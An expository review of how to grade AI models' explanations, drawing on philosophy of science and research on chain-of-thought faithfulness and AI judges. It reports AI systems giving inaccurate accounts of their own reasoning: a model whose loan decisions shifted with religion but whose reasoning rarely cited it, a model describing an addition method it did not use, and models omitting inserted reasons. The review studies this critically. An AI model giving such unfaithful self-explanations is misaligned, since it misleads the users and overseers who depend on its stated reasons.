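# Grading AI explanations by specificity and necessity rather than plausibility

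## What AI models' explanations are, and what a grader can look for

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. When someone asks a question, the model usually gives reasons with its answer, in clear and confident prose. Doctors and loan officers may use those reasons to decide whether to rely on the answer, and safety researchers read them for signs that a model is doing something its developers did not intend.

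All these readers need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The easiest test is whether it sounds right, but philosophers of science have long wanted more, and researchers have begun to turn their demands into scores for what models write. Knowing what kinds of text there are to grade makes it easier to see what such a score could measure.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

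A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, which uses it to mean a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the output. One of the paper's test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model replied 27 when its prompt included a sample problem with only the answer. When the same sample also showed the steps, the model wrote its own steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and answered correctly. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to produce such text by default, without sample steps in the prompt.

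When Wei and colleagues had models write the reasoning after the answer instead of before it, accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary prompting. So on those problems, the written steps helped produce the answer. In the same paper, they called a chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully accounting for the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

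Many later researchers assumed, without caveat, that a model's chain of thought reports what the model actually computed. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers base a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the count was 14 out of 35.

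A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought written before the answer can serve as one, but users often read the answer first and then ask for an explanation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) describes how this request starts another run of the same next-word prediction, which produces new text to satisfy the request. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to facts about the earlier run, such as which internal values led to the answer, its explanation cannot reflect them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* but conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely. Their claim is safer because a model might still describe itself correctly by inference or luck.

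A model's chain of thought can differ from the explanation it gives afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted reasons into models' chains of thought and found that the answers usually changed to match, but the models' later explanations often omitted the inserted reason. An outside grader of a closed model may have only the later explanation, because the developers do not publish the raw reasoning.

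### An account of the loan or an account of the model

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. With AI models, people confuse two such questions without noticing. One is about the subject matter, such as why a film review counts as negative or why the seasons change. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, use "explanation" in this sense, for the kind of thing a person would offer in reply to "Why does data point x have label y?" The other is about the software, such as "Why did the model answer B?" An answer that attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons well, but it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. The model may have produced the sentence because thousands of textbooks contain it.

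Often people only want an explanation of the subject matter. In Sarkar's example, a user who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an explanation of how the model wrote it would only distract them. Problems arise when a reader mistakes an explanation of the subject matter for an explanation of how the model works, or vice versa.

Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone whose debt payments exceed 43% of income. An applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,800 to existing lenders, which is 45%. The bank's model declines the application and writes, "Debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income, above the bank's limit of 43%." This explanation is hard to fault as an account of the loan. The arithmetic is right, the rule exists, and a loan officer could check both in a minute.

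An engineer at the bank then runs the application twice more, changing one detail of the original each time. When the engineer cuts the debt payments from 45% to 30% of income, the model still declines. When the engineer changes only the postcode, it approves. The postcode was driving the decision, so the model's explanation was false, even though it gave a good reason to decline the loan. "Declined because of the applicant's postcode" would have been accurate, but a postcode is a terrible reason to refuse anyone a loan.

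Each altered application is a counterfactual input, a changed version of the original question used to test whether the answer changes too. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models this way on hiring, university admission and loan decisions. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, the model treated the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and a tolerable one in the approval, and cited religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications the effect was small, with the model approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. Most of the model's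 loan decisions probably had nothing to do with religion, but a loan officer with a single explanation could not tell from the text whether religion had affected that decision.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the usual vocabulary for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. By these definitions, the bank's explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

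A plausible explanation can also be wrong about its subject. If the bank's real limit were 50%, the same sentence would be wrong about the loan but would still convince anyone who did not know the rule. How plausible an explanation seems depends largely on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis full of technical terms, which may impress a patient while a doctor sees the flaw in it.

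Jacovi and Goldberg were worried about explanations used in court. If a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes the attached explanation to be the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because the judge will act on it. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so a human rating of its quality measures plausibility, whatever the label on the rating form. A grader also should not mark an explanation down because the answer was wrong. A faithful account of a mistaken answer will contain the mistake, which is what someone debugging the model wants to see.

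An explanation can also be useful without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions with the system than without it.

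A model that can reason can still give a reason other than the one that produced its answer, partly because of how the network computes. Barez and colleagues recount a study in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. The network used more than one route at once, and one of them resembled a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one, probably because most written explanations of addition contain that method. Training is another part of the cause. Developers train models to give coherent and helpful replies, and a reply can be both without accurately describing anything inside the network.

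Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an incomplete explanation is not the same as a false one. Any prose account must leave things out, because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network. They are right, and this changes how one should read many of the reported failures. If debt and postcode had both affected the bank's decision, an explanation that named only the debt would have been true but incomplete. That defence fails in the invented case only because the engineer checked and found that cutting the debt did not change the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that, since every explanation loses some information, a grader should ask how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of passing or failing it outright.

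### AI judges, and what a good rationale earns

Reading explanations is slow and expensive, so developers hand much of it to other models. An AI judge is a language model that someone has asked to score or accept another model's output. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of the practice and described three ways to do it. The judge can pick the better of two answers, give a single answer a score, or grade an answer with a reference solution beside it. According to a survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), its output may be a number, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. (A written rationale from a judge is one more model explanation, open to the same doubts as the one under review.)

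Zheng and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human preferences, and they checked their judges by how often they agreed with human votes. This is a sensible way to build a judge of helpfulness, but for explanations it has the limit that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, because a judge that reproduced human ratings perfectly would be a perfect measure of plausibility. According to *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark built to test today's judges, it remains unclear whether they can tell reasoning that supports its answer from reasoning that only sounds plausible.

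In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) examines research in which language models predict and explain people's choices, for instance between gambles. A model that predicts choices accurately deserves credit for prediction. If it also writes a coherent and psychologically literate account of a choice, it deserves credit for generating a rationale. Credit for explaining the decision requires evidence that the account tracks what produced the choice, and Wang argues that the results researchers usually offer do not show this. A system that first predicted the choice and then attached a persuasive story to it could score just as well. To test an account that attributes a person's rejection of a gamble to loss aversion, the experimenter should change what counts as a loss and see whether the person's choices shift as the account implies.

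Wang points out that psychologists treat what people say about their choices as data that needs checking, because they know people invent reasons. Wang is replying to the objection that, since people do this too, it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard.

Wang treats a model's faithfulness about itself as a separate question, but the same reasoning applies. The bank's model deserved credit for a good rationale as soon as it wrote one. To deserve credit for explaining its own refusal, it would have had to pass a test that an invented explanation would fail, and the engineer's two trials were such a test. Testing is easier in one respect here than in Wang's field, because an engineer can put a model through the same decision a thousand times in an afternoon with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a person.

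### Questions that go beyond "does it sound right?"

Three criteria from the philosophy of science point towards tests of this kind.

The more an explanation rules out, the more specific it is, so a grader can ask how many other decisions the same words would fit. "45% against a limit of 43%" fits this refusal and few others, while "the overall risk profile gave cause for concern" would fit any refusal by the bank.

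A part of an explanation is necessary if the result would fail or change without it. A remark that the applicant changed jobs two years ago is unnecessary if the refusal is just as well supported without it. As a blunt check on chains of thought, Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a step with its logical negation; if the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to it. The grader also has to specify which result is being tested. The debt figure is necessary under the bank's rule, since without it there are no grounds to refuse, but it was not necessary for the model's behaviour.

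An explanation is falsifiable if a possible observation could contradict its predictions. The bank's explanation is falsifiable because it implies that the same applicant would pass with payments at 30% of income and that a new postcode would make no difference. The grader asks what observation would be grounds for rejecting the explanation. In this case, the engineer observed such evidence twice.

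The bank's explanation was false about the model, but it was specific enough that the engineer's two trials could expose the error. Neither trial would have contradicted the vaguer sentence about an overall risk profile.

This report reviews the evidence on whether these questions can be turned into dependable scores, starting with theory and formulas, then scores that software computes from the text and the verdicts of human readers and AI judges. It then covers experiments in which researchers remove parts of the reasoning, test the predictions that follow from explanations, and train models to do well on the scores.

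## What philosophers of science ask of an explanation

### Popper on claims that take a risk

The philosopher Karl Popper made the demand for refutable claims famous. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he traces it to Vienna in 1919, when he was comparing the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler with Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. He gives the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the murder to repression and the rescue to sublimation. An Adlerian could attribute both to feelings of inferiority, because one man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. Their admirers considered this a strength, but he came to see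 it as a weakness.

Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount. In 1919 British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun to see whether their apparent positions had shifted. If they had not, the result would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper called such a prediction risky and held that an observation supports a theory only if the result could easily have contradicted it.

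Popper had already tied risk to content in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He defined a theory's empirical content as the set of possible observations that would contradict it, so a theory that rules out more has more content. In one of his examples, "All planets move in circles" has more content than "All planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Anything that refutes the claim about ellipses also refutes the claim about circles, while a slightly flattened orbit refutes only the claim about circles. High content makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. The claim about circles has more content, yet it is false, because Kepler had found that the orbits are ellipses.

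Specificity, if anything, makes error more likely. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" gives more information than "It will rain on Friday", but it cannot be more probable, because both parts must be true. If the chance of rain on Friday is 60%, the chance of a fine Saturday is 50% and the two are independent, the chance of both is 30%. A forecaster who cared only about being right would say that it will either rain or not. Popper concluded that scientists look for theories with a lot of content that have survived serious attempts to refute them, rather than highly probable theories. Graders of explanations face the same trade-off. If they reward whatever is least likely to be wrong, they will reward the bank's vague sentence about an overall risk profile.

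A failed prediction seldom shows which assumption was wrong. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the irregularity without it. Popper accepted adding an assumption to rescue a theory if it made the whole more testable, but he objected to assumptions that only explained away the failed prediction. The assumptions that Neptune and Vulcan existed both met his condition, because astronomers could look for the planets.

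Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, doubts that refutability is relevant to explanations of an AI model's individual outputs, because each explanation concerns one outcome of one particular model. But Zukerman also accepts that an explanation's ability to handle counterfactual questions is relevant, and that is enough to make refutability relevant too. The engineer's trials refuted the bank's explanation even though it covered only one refusal.

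### Arguments with idle parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces modern debate about explanation to the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "lawful"), whose most influential version came from Carl Hempel. In 1948, Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument. Its premises must be true and entail the statement of what happened. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must fail without it. For example, an astronomer can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. For Hempel and Oppenheim, that derivation explains the position. Hempel thought that such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected.

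This is a demand for sufficiency, and two counterexamples show that sufficiency is not enough. Henry Kyburg imagined a witch who touches some table salt with a wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this sample is hexed salt in water, so it dissolves. Wesley Salmon described a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so Jones does not get pregnant. In both arguments the premises are true (supposing the witch exists), the conclusion follows and the generalisation has no exceptions, but neither argument explains why its conclusion is true.

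Hempel and Oppenheim's necessity requirement doesn't rule out the hexed salt explanation. The argument needs the generalisation that all hexed salt dissolves in water, because the conclusion doesn't follow without it, but the salt would dissolve even if nobody had hexed it. A premise can thus be necessary to an argument even though the thing it mentions makes no difference to the result. This matters when testing a model's reasoning by deleting sentences, because a deletion may invalidate the written argument without affecting whatever produced the answer.

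Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". He proposed that a factor is relevant to a result, within a given group, if the chance of the result is different with the factor than without it. Birth control pills are irrelevant to pregnancy among men, whose chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them, but relevant among women. Penicillin changes the odds of a quick recovery from a strep infection, but not for patients whose strain resists it. The same statement can therefore be relevant in one explanation and irrelevant in another, so a grader may not be able to identify the irrelevant parts from the wording alone.

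The deductive model also doesn't account for the direction of explanation. Given the angle of the sun, one can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both derivations are equally valid, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Philosophers usually say this is because an explanation has to cite causes, and the length of the shadow doesn't cause the height of the pole.

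In other cases the demand for sufficiency is too strict. Michael Scriven pointed out that people can explain a spilt inkwell by saying they knocked the desk with a knee, without citing a law or deriving anything. Hempel replied that the remark tacitly claims that some law links such knocks with such spills. If he was right, most everyday explanations are abbreviations, and a grader who requires the stated parts to entail the result will fail many good ones. Hempel's model was also never meant to cover some requests for explanation. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) mentions explaining the meaning of a cuneiform inscription and how to bake a Sacher torte. Chatbots get many such requests, and criteria for answers to why-questions do not automatically apply to them.

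John Mackie's account of causes allows for incompleteness but still excludes the hex. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he considers a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. An overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler were enough together, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The hex is not an INUS condition, because salt and water are enough without it.

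Michael Strevens turned this idea into a procedure in *Depth* (2008). One starts with a true description of the causes at work, detailed enough to entail the result, and removes as much as possible while the rest still entails it. Whatever remains made a difference to the result. Suppose a cannonball breaks a window. The gravity of Mars acts on the ball, but the window would break without it, so one removes it. One also replaces the ball's exact mass with the vaguer statement that the ball was heavy enough. Strevens requires the final version to describe a single kind of causal process, so that it doesn't become a list of every possible way to break a window.

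Strevens and Popper would judge the cannonball's exact mass differently. "A ball weighing ten kilograms hit the window" rules out more than "A heavy ball hit the window", so it has more content in Popper's sense. Strevens would leave out the exact mass because it made no difference to whether the window broke. Such detail makes a false claim easier to catch, but it gets in the way of a reader who wants to know what mattered. Anyone designing a score that rewards detail and penalises details that make no difference has to decide how much weight to give each.

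### Two meanings of "specific"

Specificity, meaning how much a claim excludes, is close to Popper's empirical content. The philosopher James Woodward instead uses the word for a property of causes. He argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should let people say how the result would have differed if the cause had been different. Some causes support only one or two such answers, while more specific causes support many.

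In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, Woodward calls a cause specific to the extent that many different states of the cause go with many different states of the effect, ideally one to one. A radio's tuning dial is more specific in this sense than its on-off switch, because the dial selects among many stations while the switch only determines whether there is sound. Similarly, a cell cannot make a protein without the enzyme that copies its DNA into RNA, but the DNA is the more specific cause, because changing its sequence can yield a huge range of different proteins, while interfering with the enzyme mostly affects whether the cell makes the protein and how much.

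The bank example shows that an explanation can be specific in one sense but not the other. "45% against a limit of 43%" is a specific claim, but under the bank's rule the debt ratio works like the switch, because 44%, 50% and 80% all bring the same refusal. "The interest rate depends somehow on the credit score" is a vague claim about a cause that may control the rate point by point. A test that varies the input and checks how finely the output follows measures Woodward's property, so even an accurate explanation of a simple cut-off would score low.

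According to Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, philosophers who think of causes in terms of interventions usually measure explanatory power by specificity, proportionality and stability. A stable connection still holds when the surroundings change. A proportional explanation has the right level of detail. The standard example is Stephen Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet card, "The card was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation and "The card was coloured" is too broad. Proportionality helps a grader more than a general preference for more or less detail, but the grader has to know how the pigeon responds to other cards before marking either explanation down.

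### Persephone and the tilt of the Earth's axis

In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues that testability gets too much credit for the success of science. His example is a Greek myth that explains winter. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release on condition that Persephone marry Hades and eat a magic seed, which compels her to visit him once a year. While Persephone is away, Demeter is sad and makes the world cold.

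The myth that Demeter's sadness causes winter is false but testable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, so a Greek who had heard about the seasons in Australia could have refuted it. Prophets who announce that the sun will go out next Tuesday also make testable predictions, as do gamblers who feel that this is their lucky night. Deutsch concludes that testable claims were always common and so cannot be what made the difference when modern science began.

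Deutsch objects to the Persephone myth because its details could be almost anything. Nothing about winter requires a marriage contract or a seed. He makes up a variant in which Persephone escapes and returns each spring to take revenge on Hades by filling the underworld with cold air. This drives the warm air up to the surface and causes summer. The variant explains the same seasons, though it is nearly the opposite of the original. In a Norse myth, the seasons follow the fortunes of the god Freyr in his war against the cold. Without their replaceable details, the Greek and Norse myths share one explanation, which is that gods cause the seasons.

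The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Sunlight then strikes that hemisphere more directly and warms the ground more. Deutsch calls this account hard to vary because every detail is needed to explain the seasons. We couldn't replace the sun with the moon, for example, the way we could replace Demeter with any number of other gods. People can check separately that a surface facing a heat source warms up more than a slanted one, and that the axis of a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing the same way. The same tilt also explains the height of the sun at different times of year.

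Deutsch argues that Greeks who learned about Australia's seasons could have saved their myth by saying that Demeter, when sad, banishes warmth from her neighbourhood into the other hemisphere. The patched myth would fit the new facts, but nobody would understand the seasons any better. By contrast, if the seasons had turned out to be the same in both hemispheres, believers in the axis-tilt theory would have had "nowhere to go". A test teaches people something only when they cannot easily adjust the refuted explanation to fit the result.

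Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues would also rule out the patched myth, since the only sign of Demeter's sadness is winter itself. One difference is that Popper's rule applies once a prediction has failed, while Deutsch would reject the myth before anyone sailed south to test it. Deutsch argues that science would be impossible if people could not reject most false theories without an experiment. Rejecting explanations this way is attractive for grading because reading an explanation takes much less work than testing it.

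Deutsch also argues that predicting something is not the same as explaining it. Someone who has watched enough magic shows can correctly predict that the balls under the cups will vanish without knowing how the trick works. But if the magician proposes to use lighted candles instead, only someone who understands the trick can tell whether it will still work. Similarly, an explanation that predicts a model's behaviour on familiar questions may still be wrong about the mechanism, and only unfamiliar questions can test whether it is right.

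Deutsch distinguishes "hard to vary" from Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation, because "Demeter did it" is very simple but also very easy to vary. Defenders of simplicity can reply that those words predict nothing, and that a version predicting when and where winter comes would need a calendar and a map, so it would no longer be short. This is a good reply for theories written out in full, and it suggests that the two criteria will often agree about them. But explanations in ordinary prose are rarely written out in full, and a short one can be as empty as a long one.

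Critics such as Dennis Hackethal object that Deutsch gives no procedure for counting variations. Every explanation has endless variants if small enough changes count, since the Earth's axis could tilt another hundredth of a degree and still produce the seasons. To score an explanation, someone has to decide which changes count as different, how big each one is, and how much damage it must do before the explanation fails. Replacing Demeter with Freyr in "Demeter did it" is a small change if we count words, but a large one if we count the mythology that comes with the name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a formula that weighs fit with the data against complexity, but its results depend on the chosen measure of complexity. Deutsch proposes later in *The Beginning of Infinity* that anyone who cannot program a thing has not understood it, and by that standard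 nobody yet understands "hard to vary".

Deutsch has an answer to this objection, but it doesn't help with scoring. He denies that people can reliably show an idea to be true or even probable, and he uses the "hard to vary" criterion to criticise explanations and compare rivals. One good variant is enough for that, and his story of Persephone's revenge discredits the myth more than any count of variants could. In Walker's interview with him, *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch takes the position that it doesn't make sense to quantify belief in scientific theories. So "hard to vary" survives the objection as advice to a critic. The objection is much more serious for anyone who wants to compute a number, because the number will depend on choices that Deutsch never made.

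### Causes that look unnecessary

Suppose two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If only one of them had fired, the prisoner would still have died, so under a simple test of necessity, neither shot caused the death. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. They are the standard problem for any rule that identifies causes by removing each candidate and checking whether the effect still occurs.

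Mackie's account can handle the firing squad, because each shot was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to kill the prisoner. But the same test also lets in causes that never operated. In an old puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's only water bottle, and another, who doesn't know about the poison, drills a hole in it. The traveller dies of thirst without drinking any of the water. The poison played no part in this death, yet it looks like an INUS condition of it, because poison in the only bottle was enough, along with the desert, to ensure a death. To get this case right, one has to trace what actually happened to the traveller.

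Another solution is to describe the result in more detail. Death from two bullets differs a little from death from one, so each shot made a difference to that exact death. But then nearly everything becomes necessary, including what the prisoner ate for breakfast. The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because almost any edit to the text will slightly shift the probability of an answer, so every word matters if the measure is sensitive enough.

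Woodward and others prefer to disable one cause and then test the other. With two rifles, for example, they would unload the first and check whether the second shot makes a difference. This gives the right answer, but the experimenter must know which other causes to disable. Ten candidate causes give 1,023 combinations to remove, and the true cause may not be among the candidates.

The bank's engineer could have run into this problem. Lowering the debt payments did not change the refusal, but the debt and the postcode could still each have been enough to cause it. In the other trial, the model approved the application with a new postcode and payments still at 45% of income, so the debt alone was not enough for a refusal. Removing one part without changing the result is weak evidence that the part played no role, which matters whenever a model's reasoning contains more than one route to its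 answer.

### Rivals that fit the same facts

Deutsch's invented myth fits the seasons exactly as well as the original does, and scientific explanations can also fit the same data equally well. Suppose a survey finds that bad sleepers get more headaches, but that the link disappears among people with equal levels of stress. Stress might cause both the bad sleep and the headaches, or bad sleep might cause stress, which then causes headaches. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a common cause and a chain of this kind imply the same pattern of statistical relevance, so more survey data of the same sort can't show which is right. But if researchers run an experiment in which they improve people's sleep, and the headaches become rarer, the chain is the better explanation.

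Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams of researchers who studied how the same neural network performs an algorithmic task. Both teams produced explanations that looked valid, but the mechanisms they proposed cannot both be right. This happened even though both teams had examined the inside of the network, which gave them far more evidence than a reader of a model's prose has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for choosing between explanations, drawn from Deutsch, Hempel and others. Whether that is the right response depends on whether explanations that do better on these criteria are more likely to be true.

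### The likeliest explanation and the loveliest

Peter Lipton pointed out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) that the "best" explanation can mean either the likeliest, which the evidence makes most probable, or the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. In Molière's joke, opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", an explanation that is very likely but gives no understanding. A good conspiracy theory is lovely because it traces many scattered coincidences to a single plot, but it is usually very unlikely. An AI judge told only to choose the best explanation could reasonably use either meaning.

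Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that on the whole they are right to. Zukerman lists the features Lipton had in mind: mechanism, precision, unification, simplicity and elegance. Lipton also named the two obvious objections. Hungerford's objection, after the novelist who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, is that loveliness depends too much on the audience to be a guide to likeliness. Voltaire's objection is that nobody has shown that we live in the loveliest of all possible worlds. Popper's argument that precision adds content, and that content lowers probability, strengthens Voltaire's objection. Any link between loveliness and truth therefore has to come from the tests that a precise theory has survived.

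Bas van Fraassen denies that most of the features on Lipton's list are linked to truth. As Zukerman reports, he divides virtues into epistemic ones, such as consistency and agreement with the data, and pragmatic ones, such as simplicity, unification and explanatory power. The pragmatic virtues are reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true, just as a map may be easier to use because it leaves out side streets that exist. Van Fraassen also argues that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, however good someone is at judging explanations. If a model produces five accounts of its own answer and all five are made up, even a perfect judge will pick a made-up one.

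Zukerman applies this division to a longer list of virtues, classing refutability as epistemic and freedom from details added just to fit as pragmatic. Deutsch would say that this is backwards, because freedom from arbitrary detail is what makes a refutation worth having. Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with Deutsch. They define explanatory virtues as reliable indicators of truth and count both falsifiability and being hard to vary among them. But their definition doesn't show that either property reliably indicates truth. Maxwell (1972) raised a similar objection in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, complaining that Popper had given no reason to think that following his rules offers a better hope of achieving the aims of science.

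The dispute stems from a disagreement about what explanations are for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts realists, who think an explanation describes things that actually exist, with anti-realists, who think it need only organise experience in a useful way. How to judge a model's account of its own answer depends largely on which of these the reader wants. Whether the account is faithful is a realist's question, which the account's usefulness doesn't settle.

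Physicists can't check whether the more elegant theories of the past were also truer, because they have no list of the true laws of nature. But engineers can train a model to refuse loans because of a postcode, collect a hundred explanations of its refusals, score them for simplicity or for how hard they are to vary, and count how often the highest-scoring explanations include the postcode.

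## Writing the criteria as formulas

Scoring those hundred explanations requires a way to measure how simple or hard to vary each one is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to provide this in their Explanatory Virtues Framework (2025), which writes most of the philosophers' criteria as formulas so that different researchers would compute the same value for the same explanation. They wrote it for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, but the formulas are general enough to try on Demeter and the bank.

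### Precision and the price of a patch

In the framework, an explanation E assigns probabilities to possible observations. Its precision is its expected log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability E gives to the data, averaged over the data expected if E were true. If there are eight possible outcomes, an explanation that gives each a probability of 1/8 has a precision of log₂(1/8), or −3 bits. One that allows only two equally likely outcomes has a precision of −1, and one that predicts a single outcome with certainty has a precision of 0, the highest possible value. Precision is close to Popper's empirical content. It doesn't depend on whether E is true, so a false explanation scores as well as an equally specific true one.

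Accuracy, written Acc(E), is the term that accounts for truth. It is the probability that E assigns to the observed data. On a log scale, the explanation that divides its probability equally among eight outcomes loses 3 bits whichever one occurs. An explanation that names a single outcome loses nothing if it is correct. If it is wrong, it has assigned the actual outcome a probability of zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity.

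Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define "hard to vary" with the function

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where k(E) is a measure of E's complexity, such as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of this function, meaning that no small edit to it gives a higher value. An edit is a list of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of symbols.

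An explanation that is 10 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2⁻⁵ scores −5 − 10 = −15. If a 6-bit patch to cover an awkward observation raises the probability of the data to 2⁻², the patched version scores −2 − 16 = −18. The patch improves the fit by 3 bits but adds 6 bits of length, so the original is better. A 2-bit patch that achieved the same fit would have raised the score to −14, and the original would then have failed the test.

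The formula has a Bayesian interpretation, which is odd given Deutsch's objections to Bayesianism. If each explanation E has a prior probability of 2 to the power of −k(E), then hv(E) is the log of its posterior probability, apart from a constant. So the hardest explanation to vary, in this sense, is one that a Bayesian who assigns higher priors to shorter programs would find more probable than its neighbours.

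The definition is also limited as a grading tool because it only gives a yes or a no. An explanation passes whether its best neighbour falls short by one bit or by twenty. The value of hv(E) can't serve as the grade either, because an explanation that scores −12 may have a better neighbour while one that scores −15 has none. A grader could instead use the gap between an explanation and its best neighbour, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't propose this. They rate four interpretability methods using a rubric with three verbal levels, and don't compute hv(E) for any of them.

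The result also depends on what counts as a neighbour. A 100-character explanation in a 27-character alphabet has about 5,500 neighbours at a distance of one edit, and nearly all of them are misspellings, so almost any text will beat them. An unnecessary clause of forty characters can survive because no small edit removes it cleanly. Changing "Demeter" to "Artemis" takes six substitutions and changes neither the length nor the predictions, so the two myths tie. The myth can pass if a local maximum may include ties, but if ties disqualify an explanation, the axis-tilt theory also fails, because "the Earth tilts" and "the Earth leans" tie too.

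An explanation's complexity depends on the language it is written in. In a language that already had a short word for the patch, the patch might take 2 bits to describe, and the verdict in the worked example would reverse. Switching between two general-purpose languages provably changes the shortest lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed a few bits. No program can compute the shortest length in every case, so a grader has to use a stand-in such as the size of a compressed file.

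Finally, Acc(E) covers only the data to which someone fitted the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reason for the criterion, however, is that a patched explanation should do worse on new observations, which they measure separately as fruitfulness. The complexity penalty is a reasonable proxy for this, since short explanations that fit well tend to fit new data too. But before the engineer ran any trials, the only data was the bank's single refusal. "Debt above 43%" and "wrong postcode" both give that refusal a probability of 1, so whichever takes fewer bits to write scores better on hv(E). The formula has no term for data not yet collected, such as the engineer's two extra trials, which distinguish the two explanations.

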